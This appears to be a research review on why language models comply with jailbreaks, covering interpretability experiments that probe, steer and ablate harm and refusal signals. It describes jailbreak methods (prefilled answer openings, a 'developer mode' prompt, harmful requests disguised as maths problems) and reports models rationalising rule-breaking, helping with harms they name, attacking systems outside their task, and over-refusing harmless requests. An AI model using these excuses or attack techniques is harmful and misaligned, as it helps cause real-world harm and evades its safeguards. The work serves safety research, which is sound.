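In 15% to 34% of samples, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, which looks like a change of mind. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of the switches, the share of refusals did not change significantly. Usually, either refusal or compliance already made up at least 95% of the answers.

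Many self-jailbreaking sentences may therefore be excuses for something the model was going to do anyway. Yong and Bach's rewriting experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measured how an excuse affects the model's activations, not how it affects the final answer. Their readings also showed that s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards compliance at the end of the request, before it had written anything.

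In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught GPT-OSS-20B a written set of rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both this model and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, both models gave harmful answers about equally often. But in 92% of the cases where it gave a harmful answer, the model taught the rules first argued that they did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original. The original often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

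If excuses were necessary for compliance, the original model should have complied less. The excuses look more like what a model writes when it has been taught both a rule and a reason to break it. The rule training also encouraged the model to discuss its rules while reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

However, there is evidence that written excuses can change a model's answer. Yong and Bach jailbroke the original Qwen model and models from other families by adding s1.1-7B's excuses to harmful requests. In Ri and colleagues' study, 87% to 98% of the switches that had a significant effect moved the answers in the direction of the text. The studies also used different models. Most of Yong and Bach's had little or no safety training after learning to reason, so they may be easier to sway.

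Reasoning also did not make the four models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Turning it on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It made three of the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B less compliant with both. Yong and Bach's repair may also reduce compliance with both kinds of request. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the collection that supplied the repair's 50 safety examples, compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

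Sometimes a model's reasoning never contains a sound judgement that an excuse could override. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 pieces of reasoning in which a model had given in to a user's misleading hint. On factual questions, the model reached the correct conclusion and then gave the wrong answer in about 35% of cases. On moral questions, the hint had shaped the reasoning itself in about 82% of cases. A hint about a moral question is not a harmful request, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model always judges correctly before it complies.

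### Harms that models name and then help with

Models' stated judgements can also differ from their actions when researchers collect the two separately. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) gave five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters 140 scenarios, each in two forms. One form asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and the other asked it to help commit the harm. The last column of the table shows the share of all model-scenario pairs in which the model clearly identified the harm in one form and gave substantial help in the other.

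| Subject | Requests for harmful help that succeeded | Harm identified, but help given |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The gap closely follows how often the models give harmful help. It is large for surveillance mostly because they nearly always help with it, so its size is weak evidence of whether they recognise the harm in surveillance better or worse than the harm in trafficking. Bugaud points out that the subjects where the models comply least have dedicated criminal laws, but with only seven subjects, this could be a coincidence.

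These figures show that the models can identify the harms, but not that they did so while helping, because the analytical prompt told them there was a harm to find. A model told to audit a surveillance system may list threats to civil liberties that it did not recognize when told to design such a system.

When a model mentions harm unprompted, that is better evidence that it recognizes the harm. In one case from *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that can use software tools, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested several frontier models for attacks on systems outside their assigned task. When the models attacked, they often considered real-world harm in their reasoning, in 40% of cases for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 99% for OpenAI's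 GPT-6 Astra. Their most common justifications were that the consequences were acceptable or that they had permission. The models also acted as if the targets were an intended part of the task, so they may have recognized a possible harm without recognizing the attack as forbidden.

### Agents that lose track of a harm

Computer-use agents operate software by reading screenshots and choosing where to click. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks for these agents in which every page is harmless by itself. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine the two facts to recognize that the booking is dangerous.

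General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the conflict, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Versions of Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 made at most 3.6% of the harmful bookings, though most of these models also left many harmless bookings undone.

Zhou and colleagues then showed models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop. The answers depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first:

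| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Said to stop a harmful booking | 62–73% | 90–97% |
| Said to stop a matching harmless booking | 38–44% | 9–15% |

Without reasoning, the models failed largely because they only weakly recognized the harm. They had read both the health note and the booking details but mostly did not connect them. They could usually report the note correctly, yet they were only 23 to 29 percentage points more likely to stop a harmful booking than a harmless one. In 98.8% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful runs without reasoning, the agent never mentioned the note before confirming the booking.

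With reasoning, the agents recognized harm well when asked about it, yet they still made 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings. In 81% to 89% of those cases, the same model had said to stop. Some agents also wrote down the conflict during the task and confirmed the booking anyway. One version of DeepSeek did this in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs. This looks much more like execution failure than a failure to recognize harm.

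The models were worse at recognising the harm in the middle of a task. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. The model said to stop 29% to 45% of the harmful bookings when the health note was in the booking site's record, but only 2% to 14% when it had read the note in an email several screens earlier.

The agent's design probably causes part of this loss. At each step, the model received the current screenshot, the two before it, and a text history that left out its earlier reasoning. By the final click, the email had usually dropped out of its input. A model can't recognise a harm from a fact it no longer has, so this failure fits neither account of what goes wrong inside the model. The same limit may explain some cases where an agent wrote down the conflict and confirmed anyway, if it wrote the warning several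 steps earlier.

The pause also shows roughly how much questioning agents changes their behavior. Asking before the final click lowered harmful bookings by 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. When the note was on the site's record, they fell by 17 to 27 points. A model that flags a harm when asked may therefore not have flagged it while it was complying.

Unprompted remarks about harm in a model's reasoning avoid this problem, but they may have little to do with what caused its action. The absence of such remarks is also weak evidence that the model failed to recognize the harm, since it can recognize harm without writing about it.

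### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Researchers can also ask emergently misaligned models about themselves instead of about a request. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then scored the models' descriptions of themselves from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

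The original models rated themselves near 0. The average self-rating rose to 0.62 after training on wrong trivia, then fell to 0.14 after further training on correct answers. The insecure-code models changed less, rising to 0.36 and then falling to 0.23. Across 15 models, the correlation between self-ratings and the harmfulness of the answers was 0.79.

This suggests that the concept of harm survives the training, because a model that had come to treat harmful behaviour as harmless should still describe itself as harmless. But a model trained to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer about itself. The original model's answer was "harmless", so the wrong answer is "harmful", and training on correct answers would change it back. This would also help to explain why the trivia models' ratings moved more than the code models' did.

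Self-ratings don't always match behaviour, either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose a description of a misaligned AI over an aligned one to describe themselves in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. A self-rating may reflect the character a model is playing, much as the persona features in GPT-4o represented a speaker, and may not involve any judgement of a request.

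A test in which each model had to pick its own answer from a pair gives better evidence that the concept of harm survives. The financial-advice model picked 99% of its very harmful answers but tended not to pick its harmless ones. The insecure-code model did the reverse, picking 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its very harmful ones. Neither model could have produced its pattern without distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

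When rating individual answers, all the models scored harmless ones as more harmful than the judge did, and harmful ones as less harmful, even when they could see the text. Weckauff and colleagues note that a misaligned character might judge harm this way, but that ordinary noise would also pull ratings towards the middle of the scale.

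## Experiments that change the harm signal directly

A model's statements about harm and a probe's reading of its activations don't show whether the harm signal affects the model's behavior. In models that handle both images and text, *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found directions that identified harmful inputs almost perfectly, but removing them either left refusals in place or made the output incoherent.

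Researchers have to change the harm signal to find out whether it affects refusal. If a disguise lowered the signal, restoring it should bring the refusal back, whereas strengthening a signal that the disguise left intact should do little.

The test needs controls. Any large disturbance can stop a model from complying, so the harm direction has to do this more effectively than a random vector of the same size. It also should not make the model refuse harmless requests, because a vector that makes a model refuse everything is not evidence about recognition.

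### How much of refusal depends on harm

The test assumes that refusal normally responds to the harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, checked this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request in each pair into the other, first along a single harm direction and then along a widening set of directions that represent moral content in general. Copying more directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals did not grow beyond that of the harm direction alone.

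Refusal in this model therefore responds to harm rather than to a general sense of right and wrong. But about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. Even if a model had lost its recognition of harm, restoring one direction would bring back only part of what refusal responds to, so a failed restoration is weak evidence for execution failure. By contrast, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broader moral content, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive.

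### Amplifying recognition with refusal disabled

*Knowing without Acting* tries to isolate recognition by first taking refusal away. The team used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they located the attention heads most responsible for refusal and disabled them, then compared harmful with benign prompts. Since the model could no longer refuse, they treated whatever still separated the prompts as recognition. Write $M$ for this difference and $C$ for the same difference in the intact model. The two axes are then roughly

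$$v_{\text{recognition}} \propto M, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto C - M$$

The subtraction cancels any effect of disabling the heads that is the same for all prompts. However, $C - M$ contains everything the heads add for harmful prompts. If the heads carry information about harm as well as refusal, the refusal axis will include both.

The subtraction also affects the cosine between the axes, because $M$ enters the refusal axis with a minus sign. If $C$ and $M$ have the same length, the cosine cannot be positive whatever the model does. The paper reports a cosine of about −0.9 in early layers and interprets it as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the answer, but part of that negative value may come from the subtraction.

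The team then added the recognition axis while the intact models read 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to make someone sleep. Half the prompts asked for stories and half for instructions.

| Model | Prompts read in a harmful sense | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Llama seldom refused, unlike Mistral and Qwen. It mostly wrote something darker and added a warning. The paper presents this as recognizing harm without acting on it, but a model doesn't have to refuse to write a story that takes a grim turn, as the paper more or less concedes.

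With the refusal heads disabled, the team amplified recognition up to 20-fold. The outputs became more explicit and the refusal rate stayed at 0%. That refusal rate was close to guaranteed, because the team had picked those heads for their role in refusal, but it does show that the amplified signal did not cause refusal by another route. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported a similar result with individual features, where suppressing the refusal features blocked the effect of the harm features that feed into them. Neither result shows what happens in an ordinary jailbreak, where all these components are still working.

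In a less prominent comparison in *Knowing without Acting*, the team subtracted the recognition axis while the models processed openly harmful requests from two collections. The share of harmful answers rose from 44% to 98% and from 66% to 88% in Mistral, and from 18% to 94% and from 4% to 44% in Qwen. In Llama it rose only from 2% to 24% and from 2% to 14%. If the axis contains only recognition, lowering recognition is enough to make some models comply, as the recognition-corruption account requires. The experiment doesn't show whether real jailbreaks lower recognition that much.

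### Refusals that return although recognition was never lost

In one kind of attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer without altering the request, so the harm signal at the request cannot change.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* studied this attack mainly in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The attack cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A harm probe still flagged every attacked request and none of the everyday Alpaca instructions. Since the attack can't affect the probe's reading, this perfect score only shows that the probe separates AdvBench requests from Alpaca ones. On XSTest, the same probe flagged 12% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, and its average score for the unsafe requests was 0.49, just under its cut-off.

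This is execution failure almost by definition, so adding more of the harm signal should have done little. Here is what happened under attack in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Vector added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction, at every token | 58% | 40% |
| Harm direction, in the answer only | 48% | 12% |
| Random direction, in the answer only | 14% | 3% |

Refusals came back in about half the cases, although the model had represented the requests as harmful throughout. The effect held up when the team computed the direction from one set of prompts and tested it on another (42%, against 13% for random directions). A returning refusal therefore does not prove that recognition had been lost, since the added signal may outweigh the effect of the opening words. A supporter of the recognition-corruption account could reply that the signal was present in the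 request but missing from the answer. The paper can't settle this, because its readings at the start of the answer mostly reflected the words there.

How strongly the model recognizes harm also seems to matter, not just whether it does. With a milder opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The harm probe predicted modestly well which requests the model would refuse (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72), while prompt length and the number of alarming words did not predict refusal.

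Adding the harm direction at every token made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, presumably because the edit changed how the model represented the request itself. The paper recommends using the direction for monitoring, not steering. Refusal directions have the same problem. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, whichever direction the team used.

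A more complete edit restored more refusals. The team averaged the activations early in the model's normal refusals, subtracted the average activations from its answers under attack, and added the difference to the model's activations during attacks. Refusals rose to 74% on new prompts, compared with 0% for a random vector. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. However, this edit is a worse test of harm recognition because the vector includes whatever the model computes in order to refuse.

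The most informative control used a base model with no safety training. When the team stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the supplied words, the share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other words changed nothing. The base model had no trained refusal to defeat, so most of the attack's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Execution fails here even though nothing has blocked the harm signal.

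### The fewest changes that undo one jailbreak

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) study why one particular jailbreak worked, because averages over many prompts can hide differences between them. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. It copies activations from the plain version into the disguised one, at one token and along one feature at a time. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, so researchers can try to identify what each one responds to.

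To choose a change, LOCA scores every token $i$ and feature $v$:

$$d_{i,v} = \left(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\right)\left((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i)\cdot v\right)$$

$D$ measures how much the model's predictions for its first word differ between the two prompts. The first factor estimates how quickly $D$ changes as the activations $h_i$ move along the feature, and the second is how far they must move to match the plain request. The change with the most negative product should reduce $D$ the most. LOCA makes that change, recalculates the products and repeats until the model's first word matches that of the original refusal.

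In Llama-3.1-8B, about six to eight changes on average in the early layers were enough. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, from about layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most changes fell on the words of the request, and by layer 15 they had shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens that follow it. This fits the view that a judgement forms over the request and turns into refusal just before the answer.

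It is harder to say whether the changes concern harm or refusal. Kumar and Ahuja examine a request about illegal firearms inside a prompt that tells Llama it is in a special developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. The second change seems to correct corrupted recognition, since the model had partly represented the request as a programming task. The first could concern either harm or refusal. The feature responds to harmful content, but the change was made at a template token, where refusal usually appears, and Kumar and Ahuja call the feature a refusal concept.

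At layer 3, the same jailbreak required five changes, which mostly weakened features for generic or harmless text. The last change strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions, which neither account explains. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted this feature.

The worked example shows that one jailbreak can weaken a harm-related feature and strengthen an innocent one at the same time. Adding a harm direction would address only the weakened feature. LOCA was designed on the expectation that different jailbreaks succeed for different reasons, but a single example can't show how much the reasons vary. The success measure is also generous, because it checks only the first word, and models sometimes begin to refuse and then comply.

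### Weights for producing harm

The experiments so far change activations, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* changes weights, to test whether a model relies on the same parts to produce harmful text and to recognise it. The team ranked the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models by their estimated contribution to harmful answers, then set the top-ranked weights to zero, except those needed for ordinary tasks. This removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. It lowered Llama's StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 when the opening of the answer was supplied.

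The weights are largely shared between kinds of harm. Removing those identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. Removing an equally large random set of weights had no effect.

To test recognition, the team asked the models whether requests were harmful:

| Model and weights removed | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Harmful requests refused |
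|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 99% | 2% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, producing harm | 100% | 32% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, producing harm | 90% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, detecting harm | 0% | 0% | 81% |

A model's ability to produce harmful content can evidently be damaged while most of its ability to identify harm survives. The separation is incomplete, though, since Llama began calling a third of harmless requests harmful. The altered models also refused many of the questions about harm (Qwen refused 91%), so the team had to supply the start of the answer to get these figures.

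In the last row, Qwen without its detection weights answered "No" every time it was asked whether a request was harmful, but still refused 81% of harmful requests. It may only have lost the ability to answer "Yes" to this question, so the result doesn't show that refusal can happen without recognition. It could still explain quite well why a request was harmful, scoring 4.5 out of 5 compared with 5.0 before. The model's stated judgments about harm are at least partly separate from what makes it refuse. In Llama, the team could not remove detection without also damaging factual recall and coherence.

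Removing the weights for refusal also made models worse at judging whether requests were harmful, which is evidence against the execution-failure account. If refusal were only a final step after recognition, removing it should leave recognition intact. Depending on the removal method, Qwen identified only 18% or 63% of harmful requests, and Llama called 39% or 63% of harmless ones harmful. After the more aggressive removal, which took out about 2,600 times as many weights, Qwen explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase might refer to pirate-themed games. Some of these errors may come from collateral damage, or from damage to how the models answer questions about harm. But the results make a clean boundary between recognition and refusal less likely.

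Refusal weights are also concentrated in fewer layers than the weights for harmful production. Removing refusal weights from five to seven adjacent layers worked as well as removing them from the whole network. In Llama these were layers 11 to 15, close to where inserting clean activations began to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. No similarly narrow band of layers accounted for harmful production in any of the three models.

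### One vector, one layer, small models

A vector that restores refusal may represent harm, refusal or both. This ambiguity also affects the repair in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Training can make the two harder to separate. Chua and colleagues trained a model to couple its harm and refusal directions, after which moving the model along one would also move it along the other.

It isn't always clear what counts as refusal, either. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that a model that says "No" to a question about harm is answering the question, not refusing to. An experiment that only looks for words of refusal can therefore count refusal as restored when the model's decision hasn't changed.

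Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. The supplied-opening study reproduced its basic result at 14 billion, but the attack was already weaker at 7 billion, and the return of refusals did not replicate cleanly there. Larger models with more safety training may connect recognition and refusal differently.

The choice of layer limits what any single edit can establish. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which harmful inputs were easiest to separate from harmless ones at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing up to layer 18 and stayed nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. When the harm direction was added at layer 10, its effect on refusal words faded before the output. Someone who tested only that layer might wrongly conclude that harm plays no part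 in refusal. Conversely, if an edit at layer 11 restores a refusal, later layers can respond to a harm signal placed there, but the model may normally form that signal earlier or spread it over several tokens and layers.
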